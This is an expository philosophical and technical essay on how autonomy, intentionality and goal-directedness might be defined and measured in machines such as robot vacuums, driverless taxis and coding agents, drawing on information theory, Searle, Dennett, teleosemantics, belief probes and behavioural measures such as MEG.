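Empowerment measures an agent's potential influence instead of its actual behaviour. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in *Empowerment* (2005), partly as a general-purpose goal for artificial agents. They start from the observation that animals and people often do better in situations with more options. Counting possible actions is not enough to measure those options, because different actions may have the same result, and one action may have several.

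They therefore treat the link from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a communication channel. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the most information that the agent's choice of actions could carry into what it senses afterwards:

*Emp* = max *I*(*A*; *S*<sub>later</sub>),

where *A* is a sequence of actions, *S*<sub>later</sub> is the sensor reading that follows, and the maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

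Suppose a robot on a grid can sense its position and has five actions: stay put, or move one cell north, south, east or west. In an open cell, the five actions lead to five different positions, so its one-step empowerment is log<sub>2</sub> 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying put, so only three outcomes remain and empowerment falls to log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the position sensor broke, empowerment would be 0 everywhere, even though the robot could still move.

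Refusing an agent permission lowers its empowerment in the same way a wall does. If a user refuses every request a coding agent makes to delete a file, all those requests have the same result, so the agent's empowerment falls. A person can therefore change the score even though the measure has no term for people.

But empowerment doesn't distinguish between useful and useless control. Klyubin and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a creature living in the dark that can produce a flash and see it, which adds to its empowerment whether or not the flash is useful. Likewise, a coding agent that can write any 1,000 bytes to a file and read them back has at least 8,000 bits of empowerment, far more than the robot on the grid, even if it has done nothing useful. Empowerment also doesn't show whether an agent uses its options, so an agent that could go anywhere but always stays put has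 the same score as one that explores.

### Clocks and boundaries

Measures of self-determination tend to give high scores to clocks, even though clocks don't respond to their surroundings. A clock with only an hour hand, started at a random hour and checked once an hour, has 12 states. The present hour determines the next one, so both information measures give the clock log<sub>2</sub> 12, or about 3.58 bits. A clock that also shows the minutes and is checked once a minute has 720 states and scores about 9.49 bits, but showing the time more precisely shouldn't make a clock more autonomous.

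One reply is that the scores are correct, because a clock does determine its own next state and self-determination is only one sense of autonomy. Another is to require that the system also carry information about its surroundings. Subtracting the conditioned measure from the unconditioned one gives what Bertschinger and Olbrich call non-trivial informational closure. It is positive when the system's state already contains the information its surroundings would provide about its future. A clock in a windowless room scores 0 because its state carries no information about its surroundings.

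The scores change, however, if the same clock sits by a window and its surroundings include the position of the sun. The sun's position now predicts the hour hand, so the conditioned score falls to 0 and the closure score rises to 3.58 bits, even though the clock itself hasn't changed. Empowerment avoids this problem because a clock has no actions to choose between, so it scores 0 in either room.

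The example with the sun is one case of a wider problem. Somebody has to decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings, and for the coding agent this choice can determine the scores. If the conversation log is part of the agent, the agent's state changes at every step and strongly affects what it does next. If the log is part of the surroundings, the agent is just a language model that keeps nothing between runs, and both scores are 0.

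Krakauer and colleagues show that neither measure can fall when the system gets bigger. An observer could keep raising the score by counting the remote helper, the traffic lights and eventually the whole city as part of the taxi. They propose calculating the system's boundary instead of leaving it to the observer. The analyst adds variables to the system one at a time, and has grounds to keep an addition if it raises autonomy and reduces the flow of new information from outside.

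This rules out some bad boundaries. Counting an unrelated wall clock as part of a robot vacuum would raise the vacuum's score by 3.58 bits without reducing its dependence on outside information, so the clock stays out. The vacuum's battery gauge would probably be included, because it helps predict when the vacuum will return to its charger. The analyst must still choose what to record and how often, and Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that the relevant regularities may not show up on a badly chosen time scale.

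The observer's choice doesn't make the scores arbitrary, because anyone can repeat the calculation once they know the boundary, the variables and the time step. Similarly, a driving level makes sense once we know the conditions it applies to. But we can't compare two scores from different boundaries, or quote one without saying where the system ends.

### Where the goals come from

Other accounts would exclude the clock from the start, because it has no goals of its own. Luck and d'Inverno (1995), in *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, use a formal specification language to define three kinds of thing, each a subset of the one before:

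- An object has attributes and can take part in actions.
- An agent is an object that serves a goal, which may be someone else's.
- An autonomous agent also has motivations, which are desires or preferences that can generate goals.

A cup is an agent while it holds someone's coffee, even though it has no mind. Whether it counts as an agent depends partly on the observer. A waiter who thinks a customer still wants her half-full cup of tea would see the cup as her agent, while a waiter who thinks she has left would see it as just an object. A clock can be an agent in the same modest sense, but it isn't autonomous.

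Motivations are more general than goals. Greed, for example, is a motivation that may generate the goal of robbing a bank. In Luck and d'Inverno's main example, a factory robot has motivations of achievement, hunger and self-preservation. It normally fits tyres to cars, but it sets itself the goal of recharging when its power runs low, or of pausing when it is about to overheat. They call this robot autonomous because nobody imposes those goals on it.

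By that standard, a robot vacuum that stops cleaning to recharge is autonomous too. The owner sets the cleaning job, but the vacuum generates the goal of recharging. A critic would say that the manufacturer wrote a rule that sends the vacuum to the charger when its battery is low. Luck and d'Inverno leave the question of how motivations produce goals to later work, so their framework gives no clear way to tell a motivation from an ordinary rule. Someone could say that a thermostat has a motivation of comfort, which generates the goal of warming the room. Since they treat autonomy as something a system either has or lacks, the thermostat would then be as autonomous as its owner.

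Cristiano Castelfranchi, who also linked autonomy to motivation in the 1990s, added that an agent with goal autonomy adopts someone else's goal only if doing so serves a goal it already has. A taxi driver takes a passenger to the airport because she wants the fare, and she may refuse if the fare is too low. A driverless taxi accepts any permitted destination because its makers built it to, so it has no goal autonomy in this sense.

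A coding agent that refuses to write a virus looks a little more like the human driver. But its developer probably trained it to refuse, so the question about the vacuum's rule comes up again. People also get many of their motives from upbringing and evolution, so an outside origin alone can't disqualify a goal. A better test might be whether the system can revise the goal for reasons of its own, but neither account provides a way to measure this. Any account of this kind also faces the problem of whether goals are in the system at all or only in an observer's description of it.

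### Living systems as the standard

The strictest accounts take living things as their model. *A Systematic Approach to Autonomous Agents* borrows three conditions for agency from biology, as set out in a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. A bacterium in a pond meets all three. It has individuality because it builds the membrane that separates it from the pond. Its relation to the pond is asymmetrical because it propels itself rather than just drifting. Its behaviour has a norm because it will die if it keeps swimming away from food.

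This directly answers the problem of boundaries, since the system makes its own boundary and the observer only has to find it. It also excludes clocks, because people assemble them and a clock has nothing at stake in whether it runs fast or slow. But it excludes every other machine as well. The same survey quotes Moreno and Mossio as saying that a system with both metabolism and agency is autonomous, "and therefore a biological organism".

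*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the three conditions to large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT. It concludes that a model fails on individuality, because it isn't the product of its own activity, and on normativity, because it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It partly fails on asymmetry, because it isn't the lasting source of its interactions. A coding agent arguably does better on asymmetry, since it may take hundreds of steps after a single request, but it would still fail on individuality and normativity.

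| Account | Verdict on a wall clock | Who or what sets the boundary | Can a machine that doesn't maintain itself qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioned measure | High, unless the surroundings also show the time | The observer, or a search for the best boundary | Yes |
| Unconditioned measure | High | The observer, or a search for the best boundary | Yes |
| G-autonomy | High, unless the surroundings also show the time | The observer, by choosing the variables | Yes |
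| Empowerment | 0 | The observer, by choosing the actions and sensors | Yes |
| Motivations | Not autonomous | The observer, who also decides which rules are motivations | Yes |
| Goal autonomy | Not autonomous | The observer, who also decides which goals are the system's own | Yes, in principle |
| Biological conditions | Not an agent | The system itself | No |

No deployed agent maintains itself the way a cell does. The robot vacuum recharges its battery but can't make a new one. A coding agent with enough permissions might repair the program that runs it, which is closer, but people still supply the electricity and replace the broken chips. If a driverless taxi drives badly, its passengers suffer and its operator may lose money, but the taxi has nothing to lose. If a standard rates all these machines the same, a buyer or regulator can't use it to determine which of them depends more on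 its surroundings.

Defenders of the biological view can reply that they want to know what makes something an agent in its own right, not to rank machines, and that "no machine so far" is an informative answer. They can also distinguish two kinds of autonomy. As Albantakis reports, Moreno, Etxeberria and Umerez (2008), in *The autonomy of biological individuals and artificial models*, separate constitutive autonomy, which concerns how a system produces and maintains itself, from interactive autonomy, which concerns how it deals with its environment. Machines can then differ in interactive autonomy even if they all lack the constitutive kind. Albantakis's own comparison of evolved agents likewise leaves out self-maintenance and measures only how far each agent's states and actions come from within.

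## What would make a machine's states be about anything?

A machine has a goal of its own only if some state of the machine is about the outcome it is trying to produce, such as a warm room or a set of passing tests. Accounts of autonomy based on a system's own goals therefore depend on intentionality. Modern discussion of intentionality goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano (1838–1917), who held that a mental state presents an object to the mind.

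Thoughts can be about things that don't exist, which makes intentionality hard to explain in physical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* credits a simple version of this problem to Roderick Chisholm: the sun can't shine on a garden that isn't there, but someone can hope to meet a unicorn. A driverless taxi may brake for a pedestrian who turns out to be a reflection in a shop window. If we call that a mistake, we imply that some state of the taxi was about a pedestrian when there wasn't one.

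Philosophers distinguish original from derived intentionality. A red traffic light means "stop" only because people agreed that it would, so its intentionality derives from their thoughts. A thermometer's "19" also seems to have derived intentionality, since the maker printed the scale. Original intentionality doesn't derive from any other intentionality, and most people assume their own beliefs have it. The main dispute about machines is whether any of them could have original intentionality.

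### The Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program could never be enough to give a machine intentionality. His main example was a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man storms out of a restaurant because his hamburger arrived burnt, it could answer that he hadn't eaten the hamburger, a detail not in the story. Supporters of what Searle called "strong AI" held that such a program literally understands the story.

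Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a supply of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching Chinese symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules he passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. The argument has three premises:

1. A program is purely formal, meaning that it handles symbols only by their shape.
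2. A person who knows no Chinese could carry out any such program by hand and still not understand Chinese.
3. If carrying out the right program were enough for understanding, that person would understand Chinese.

It follows that carrying out a program isn't enough for understanding, or for any other state with intentionality.

A common objection to the third premise, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise everything and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. This doesn't settle the matter, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, just as a woman's heart can weigh 300 grams when she doesn't. But Searle also asks what reason there is to think that anything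 in the man understands Chinese, apart from the good answers, which are the evidence in dispute. Without such a reason, the systems reply is possible but unsupported.

The robot reply holds that if the computer sat inside a robot with a camera and limbs, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply has already given up the claim that understanding is only a matter of handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols now come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He is doing the same work as before, so he concludes that the body has added no understanding. He could say the same of a driverless taxi, whose computer receives numbers from cameras and sends numbers to the brakes.

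The man's ignorance may prove less than Searle thinks. The man does the job of a processor, and nobody expects a single nerve cell to know that it is connected to an eye. If the connection itself gives the robot's states their meaning, the man doesn't need to know about it.

Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might have intentionality too, if that stuff had the same causal powers as a brain. But he doesn't specify those powers, so we don't know what to look for. He also accepts that if a robot behaved just like a person, it would be rational to credit it with mental states until we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour. We already know that the taxi and the coding agent run on programs, so on his view no behavioural test could give us grounds for attributing intentionality to either.

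### Connecting words to things

Stevan Harnad turned Searle's worry into an engineering problem in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find that every definition leads only to more Chinese words. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round and called the difficulty of getting off it the symbol grounding problem. Words in a book get their meaning from the people who read them, but Harnad required some symbols to get theirs from the world, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains.

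In Harnad's solution, a system first learns to recognise horses and stripes from sensory input and attaches a name to each. It can then learn other words by description. If someone tells it that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it should be able to recognise the first zebra it meets.

*Language Writ Large* (Harnad, 2024) distinguishes a machine that matches people only in conversation from a robot that also matches them in dealing with the things it talks about. A practical test for a single word would be whether the machine can pick out the right objects with its own sensors. A robot vacuum that recognises socks and steers around them passes a modest version of this test for "sock". A model that handles only text can't take the test. The coding agent falls in between, since it can't find a hamburger but can open the file it has named.

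Researchers disagree about how much of the symbol grounding problem remains unsolved. Luc Steels declared it solved after experiments in which robots developed shared names for colours they could see. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) argues that the problem was badly posed because it assumes a symbol system supplied by a designer. Searle could still object that a person inside a robot that passed Harnad's test could manipulate its symbols without understanding them.

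### Information and function

Fred Dretske tried to explain meaning in terms of information. A doorbell's ring carries the information that someone is pressing the button, as long as nothing else makes it ring. Information in this sense can't be false, because if a short circuit sets off the bell, the ring doesn't carry that information. To explain how beliefs can be false, Dretske added the idea of function. On his account, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating, and it misrepresents when it fails to perform that function.

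If a designer gives an internal state its function, the state's meaning is derived from the designer's purposes. Dretske thought that learning could supply a function without anyone's purposes, when an organism comes to rely on an internal state because of what the state indicates. *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (Dennett, 1988) quotes a letter in which Dretske accepts that an artefact could in principle acquire original intentionality in this way, though not from the moment it was made.

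A thermostat has only derived intentionality on this account. The bend of its metal strip carries information about the temperature, and an engineer connected the strip to the boiler for that reason. If someone holds a candle under the strip, it misrepresents the room's temperature, but only relative to the engineer's purpose.

The case for meaning is stronger in a trained network. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's connections to reduce its errors. If an internal state in the taxi's network comes to control the brakes because it indicated pedestrians, it seems to have a function that no engineer gave to that particular state. Jerry Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between learning, when a state acquires its meaning, and later use, when it can be wrong. Fodor argued that any such line in an animal's life is arbitrary. Many networks have this line,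 because engineers stop the training before release. It is harder to say whether the function is independent of human purposes, since people chose the training examples and decided what counted as an error.

Ruth Millikan's account focuses on whatever uses a signal. *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016) explains it with monkeys' alarm calls. One monkey produces the call and others respond, and the call's content is the circumstance in which their response would help them survive. If they respond by climbing trees, which helps only when there is a leopard, the call means that there is a leopard.

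The two accounts can disagree about errors. A frog will snap at a lead pellet as readily as at a fly. If its visual signal means only "small dark moving thing", which is what it most directly indicates, the frog has made no mistake. On Millikan's account, the signal means food, because swallowing the object helps the frog only if it is food, so the frog is wrong about the pellet. Similarly, if the taxi brakes for a life-size poster of a pedestrian, its state is wrong, provided training favoured that state because it helped the taxi avoid real people.

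On Millikan's account, the thermostat's strip could mean "the room is too cold", because that is when switching on the boiler does its job. But the strip is there because it served its makers' purposes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a naturalistic theory requires a selection process that doesn't itself depend on intentions, though this process may be learning rather than evolution. Network training is a mixed case, because the algorithm has no intentions but the people who set its target do. Their intentions may not matter much, since people also bred sheepdogs for their own purposes, and hardly anyone thinks a sheepdog's perception of a sheep gets its meaning from the breeder.

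Both accounts require evidence about the machine's internal workings and its history. A researcher would need to show that a state tracked pedestrians during training, that it affects the brakes, and that training kept it because this link improved results. If the state had no effect on anything, that would count against its having that content. Behaviour alone can't decide the question, because these theories make the content of present thoughts depend on history, as Godfrey-Smith (1998) notes in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*. They imply that a network that got exactly the same connections by chance would drive just as well but have states about nothing, which critics find hard to believe.

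### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from prediction. In the intentional stance, we work out what a system ought to believe and want given its situation, and predict that it will act accordingly. In the physical stance, we predict from the laws of physics, and in the design stance, we assume that a thing will work as designed. Using the design stance, we can predict what an alarm clock will do without knowing what is inside it.

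Dennett claims that if we can reliably predict much of a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, that is enough for it to really have beliefs. One objection is that everything would then qualify. For example, we could predict that a lectern will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the world and wants to stay there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew that it wouldn't move, so attributing beliefs and desires to it adds no predictive power.

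Another worry is that beliefs would then exist only for observers who aren't clever enough to do without them. Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers from physics alone. He argues that they would still miss something real. The broker could have placed the same order by any number of other movements, with the same effect on the market, and only a description in terms of what she wants groups these movements together. (Whether people actually describe machines this way is a separate question.)

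On this view, a thermostat has a few beliefs with very little content. Dennett notes that the same device could control the water level in a tank, so little about it ties its states to heat. If engineers give it a visual sensor to detect shivering occupants, some facts about geography and the task of buying its own fuel, each addition makes it harder to use the device for another job without changing its internal workings, and its states become more specifically about room temperature. Dennett sees only differences of degree here, with no point at which real representation begins.

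The evidence for attributing beliefs and desires to a machine is a gain in prediction, which later researchers have tried to express mathematically. If beliefs and desires predict what a coding agent will do across many unfamiliar bugs, and no comparably simple description of its design does, that counts in favour of the attribution, whereas a short rule that predicts equally well counts against it. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes the stricter condition that the attribution must unify cases that no single mechanism unifies. An animal meets this condition because it seeks food in many ways in response to many different cues, and no single mechanism explains just those cases. A thermostat doesn't, because one simple mechanism explains its behaviour.

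Dennett also denies that human intentionality is special. His 1988 essay describes a vending machine that goes into a certain state when it accepts an American quarter. If its owners move it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which are the same size and metal, that state means something else, though nothing inside the machine has changed. Most philosophers accept this for vending machines. Dennett extends it to people by imagining a robot that someone builds to protect her body while she hibernates until 2401. The robot has to find energy, make plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. He argues that if the robot's intentionality is merely derived because it exists to preserve its owner, then ours is derived too, because natural selection built us to preserve our genes.

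Dennett recognises that genes have no thoughts from which ours could derive their meaning. He concludes that there is no deeper fact about what our thoughts mean than the best interpretation of what they are for. Someone who follows Millikan on selection could conclude instead that a process without intentions can produce original intentionality. On either view, we can't conclude that the taxi's states lack the kind of meaning ours have just because people built it.

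Dennett's orders of intentionality give another sense in which intentionality comes in degrees, by counting the layers of mental states a description requires. The table applies them to a coding agent and includes checks a tester might use.

| Order | Description of the agent | A possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | It prints a progress bar, and no belief or desire is needed to explain it | A fixed rule predicts the behaviour |
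| First | It believes that the cookie settings cause the bug | Change the settings and see whether its plan changes |
| Second | It believes that the user thinks the bug is on the login page | Give the user a false belief and see whether the agent corrects it |
| Third | It wants the user to believe that it knows the cause | Tell it that the user already believes this and see whether it stops offering reassurance |

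A tester should use the lowest order of intentionality that explains the behaviour, because an agent that writes "you may be thinking" might have picked up the phrase from its training text without keeping track of anyone's thoughts. The orders grade how complicated a state's content is, not how genuine its intentionality is, so even a third-order description could be a figure of speech.

### Do language models refer to anything?

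A language model trained only on text seems stuck on Harnad's merry-go-round, where symbols lead only to other symbols. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) traces the sceptical case to Bender and Koller, who define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. By that definition, a model that has seen only words would have no access to meaning.

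Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, reply that the words in the training text already have a history of use by people. Suppose Lucy has heard of the mathematician Peano only in passing, and her only belief about him is false. Her word "Peano" still refers to him, because she got it from people who used it that way. A model may get the name in the same way. On this view, the relevant evidence is where a word came from, so a bad model could refer to Peano just as a good one could. If the training text were random strings that happened to contain "Peano", the model's word would refer to nobody.

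*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Lucy can intend to talk about Peano, however little she knows about him, whereas a model has no such intentions. If so, the history of the word isn't enough, and we must first find out whether the model has mental states. Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, also denies that a model belongs to the chain of speakers who passed the name on, but thinks its designers' intentions can give its sentences meaning, which would be derived intentionality.

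In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask how far a language model resembles a library or a photocopier, which passes on meaning without adding any. They argue that even a new sentence may inherit its meaning from human writing. New names for new things are harder to explain this way. If a coding agent finds an unknown fault, calls it "the Tuesday bug" and keeps using the name consistently, the name has no earlier human use from which to inherit its meaning. Beliefs and intentions would easily explain how the agent uses the name, and on interpretationism the agent can have them if they explain its behaviour well. This view is close to Dennett's and doesn't require the agent to be conscious. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman have since applied it to the question of what ChatGPT wants. For an interpretationist, consistent use of newly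 coined names is evidence that an agent has beliefs and intentions, and use that becomes inconsistent when the conversation changes is evidence against it.

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Mollo and Millière (2023) apply ideas about information and function to models that represent words as lists of numbers. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and argue that the central one, a connection between internal states and things in the world, doesn't require a body. Text carries information about the world, and people then tune many models by rating their answers. If raters prefer true answers, tuning can favour internal states because they track facts and not just likely wording. Mollo and Millière think that some models achieve this in limited domains even without ratings. Their claim would gain support from evidence that feedback about the world shaped a model's states, and lose it if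 those states were found to track only patterns in text.

Whether large language models understand anything remains an open question. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding makes it possible for a state to be wrong about things in the world, such as the city of Paris. A state that is only about text can be wrong only about text, such as which word comes next.

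### What would count as a belief?

A belief needs more than a connection to the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations and for stable dispositions to act on them. They argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation, including those based on information and function, but they find the evidence about action inconclusive. The evidence for stable dispositions would be stronger if a model acted consistently on the same apparent belief in different settings, and weaker if it changed course whenever someone reworded the question.

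Chalmers (2025) argues in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that finding concepts inside a model isn't enough to explain what it does. A researcher might find that a coding agent represents tests and failure without knowing whether it represents the proposition that the tests are failing. Even if it does represent this, the agent might believe it, want it, or be supposing it in order to plan. Chalmers proposes the goal of "thought logging", which means keeping a running record of a system's beliefs, desires and other attitudes. To log an entry about the tests, a researcher would need evidence that distinguishes believing they are failing from supposing it.

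Researchers often look for beliefs with a probe, a small program trained to read off from a model's internal activity whether the model treats a sentence as true. A probe may work on the sentences used to train it and fail elsewhere. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for the internal state that a probe finds:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on subjects where the model should be well informed.
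- **Coherence:** it fits together across related sentences, so that if "the tests pass" is 90% likely, "the tests don't pass" is 10% likely.
- **Uniformity:** the model represents truth in the same way across different subjects.
- **Use:** the state affects what the model does.

No single criterion is enough. For example, many internal patterns may be roughly coherent but have nothing to do with belief. Coherence and uniformity also come in degrees, so the answer need not be yes or no.

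The use criterion allows a fairly direct experiment. Suppose a probe finds a state in the coding agent that seems to encode "the tests are failing", and a researcher changes that state to encode the opposite. If the agent stops editing and reports that the job is done, the state was guiding its work. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the probe may have found information the model contains but doesn't use. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that many accounts of belief don't require internal representations at all. An interpretationist could therefore accept that the search for a representation had failed and still say that the agent believes the tests are failing, as long as that belief predicts what it does next.

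## How can goal-directedness be measured from behaviour?

If we know a system's goal, we can often predict what it will do. But we can't conclude that a system has a goal just because its behaviour is the best way to achieve that goal, since any behaviour is the best way to achieve some goal. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner jammed against a table leg is behaving optimally if its goal is to push against table legs.

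McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that for any deterministic system, there is some goal, in some imagined world, for which the system's behaviour is the only best choice. They imagine a world where any action other than the one the system takes makes success impossible. Attributing such a goal to the system adds no predictive power, as with the beliefs attributed to a lectern in Dennett's example.

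Measuring goal-directedness therefore requires a reason to attribute one goal to a system rather than another, and sometimes to attribute none. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) mentions two remedies. One is to penalise complicated goals. The other is to consider only goals about results, such as how clean the floor is, and not goals about the system's own actions.

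### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a contest between two kinds of explanation. A "device" explanation is a rule that takes the system from what it senses to what it does. An "agent" explanation is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually picks the best action for reaching it. Both kinds start with equal odds, and Bayes' rule then gives

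*P*(agent | behaviour) = *A* / (*A* + *D*),

where *A* is the probability that the agent explanations gave to the observed behaviour, and *D* is the probability that the device explanations gave to it. Nobody knows the goal or the rule in advance, so *A* is a weighted average over a list of goals and *D* is a weighted average over a set of rules.

One test of this method uses a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. If the triangle is modelled as a device, it can react only to its last move and to whatever is directly in front of it. This gives 24 possible situations, and a rule picks one of four moves for each, so there are more than 100 trillion possible rules. If the triangle is modelled as an agent, it wants to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, the program works out the quickest moves from every square, and the triangle is assumed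 to make one of them most of the time. Because its error rate is unknown, the program averages over all possible rates.

The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of explanation assigned to a path. Lower values are better, and a value lower by 1 multiplies the odds in favour of that explanation by about 2.7.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
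| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, with a probability of 92% |

The straight path favours the agent explanation by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy walk to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because the balloon is hard to reach and a simple reaction rule would be unlikely to get there. The random walk shows a weakness of the method. Giving each of the four moves an equal chance at every step would score 138.6, which is better than both explanations. The 92% therefore means only that the device explanation fit the walk less badly than the agent explanation did.

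Orseau and colleagues regard a thermostat as a borderline case, since the rule "heat if it's too cold" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A network within the Go program AlphaGo reacts to each position without looking ahead, but they consider it easier to describe as an agent because its rule is a huge list of numbers, while its goal is just to win.

These comparisons depend on how we measure simplicity. If a device explanation can be any computer program, it can include a planner and a goal. The agent explanation's advantage is then limited by the length of the planner's code, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for their running time. But this could make everything look like an agent, so they would also penalise goals more heavily. Behaviour alone doesn't determine how large these penalties should be.

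### Predicting choices from a goal

MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming a goal than by guessing at random. They call this measure maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

The calculation starts with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. It doesn't assume that the system pursues good outcomes competently. For every level of success the system could have, it takes the most random behaviour that achieves that level, so the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the success rate. For a single choice, this makes the probability of an option proportional to e<sup>β*u*</sup>, where *u* is the option's expected utility and β says how reliably the system picks good options. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it almost always chooses the best option. MEG uses whichever β predicts the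 system best:

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> E [ Σ ( log<sub>2</sub> π<sub>β</sub>(*d* | *s*) − log<sub>2</sub> (1/*n*) ) ].

Here *s* is what the system observes, *d* is the choice it makes, *n* is the number of options, and π<sub>β</sub> is the predicted policy. The sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behaviour. The score is in bits. (The paper uses natural logarithms, so its figures are about 0.69 times as large.)

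Suppose a mouse stands between two squares, one of which contains cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse can tell which. A random guess gives each side a probability of one half, whose base-2 logarithm is −1.

- If the mouse always goes to the cheese, we can predict its choice with certainty. The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the score is 0 − (−1) = 1 bit.
- If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%. The average logarithm is 0.8 log<sub>2</sub> 0.8 + 0.2 log<sub>2</sub> 0.2, or about −0.72, and the score is about 0.28 bits.
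- If it goes to the cheese 50% of the time, assuming the goal doesn't help, and the score is 0.

A mouse that never goes to the cheese also scores 1 bit, because always avoiding the cheese is as goal-directed as always finding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that we could give such cases a negative score.

A mouse that always turns left scores 0 for the goal of getting cheese because, although we can predict its movements perfectly, the cheese's location doesn't affect them. If we allowed goals about the mouse's own movements, it would score a full bit for the goal of turning left, and the problem of the table leg would return. This is why MacDermott and colleagues see little use in measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes. For a coding agent, a better target would be whether the tests pass.

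MEG is always 0 for results that the system can't affect, and it doesn't change if we double all the utilities. But its maximum grows with the number of decisions, so a thermostat that makes 1,000 correct on-or-off decisions could score 1,000 bits, while the mouse can't score more than 1. The total measures the amount of evidence of a goal, not how intensely the system pursues it.

The measure also can't always distinguish a final goal from a step towards it. Suppose a driverless taxi's choices affect whether a passenger catches her flight only by changing when she arrives. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the taxi must then score at least as high for arrival time as for catching the flight. A tester can therefore look for evidence of goal-directedness in earlier outcomes, such as arrival time, but can't conclude from a high score that arrival time is the taxi's final goal.

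### When the goal is unknown

If we don't know the goal, we can try many utility functions and keep the one that gives the highest score. For the mouse there are effectively only three: it prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or doesn't care. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues use a neural network as the utility function and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best utility function, so it gives only a lower limit on the true score.

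They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent walks from the top left corner towards a goal at the top right, while a wind sometimes blows it towards a cliff along the top edge. In one experiment, the agent made some of its moves at random.

| Share of random moves | Score for the goal it was given | Score for the best goal found |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 11.0 |
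| 50% | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.09 |

Both scores (in natural-log units) fall as the agent gets more random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising, since an agent that makes nine good moves in ten scores only 2.4 for its actual goal. This is probably because MEG models costly mistakes as rarer than harmless ones, whereas this agent's mistakes are as likely to take it towards the cliff as anywhere else. A low score can therefore mean that a system's mistakes don't follow the pattern the model assumes.

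In the other experiment, the agent always played perfectly, but the goal area grew from one square to four. Its score for the given goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose to 18.9 with four. An easier goal generally gives weaker evidence, because more policies do well at it by accident. The score for the best goal found by search stayed between 32 and 36, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal described that behaviour better. With one square, the search averaged 34.3, less than the given goal's 37.8, so it was missing better goals even on a grid this small.

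Both experiments used policies whose goals the researchers already knew. Applying MEG to a real taxi would require a simulator for testing other policies, and the calculation may be too slow for a system that complicated. MEG also measures goal-directedness only in the situations a system usually encounters, so two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and take them to different parts of the grid.

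### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. Under a measure that considers only what a system does, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might count as having the goal of stopping the water. The paper raises this example against Orseau and colleagues. If the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same, whereas a plumber who knew about the wider pipe would use something bigger.

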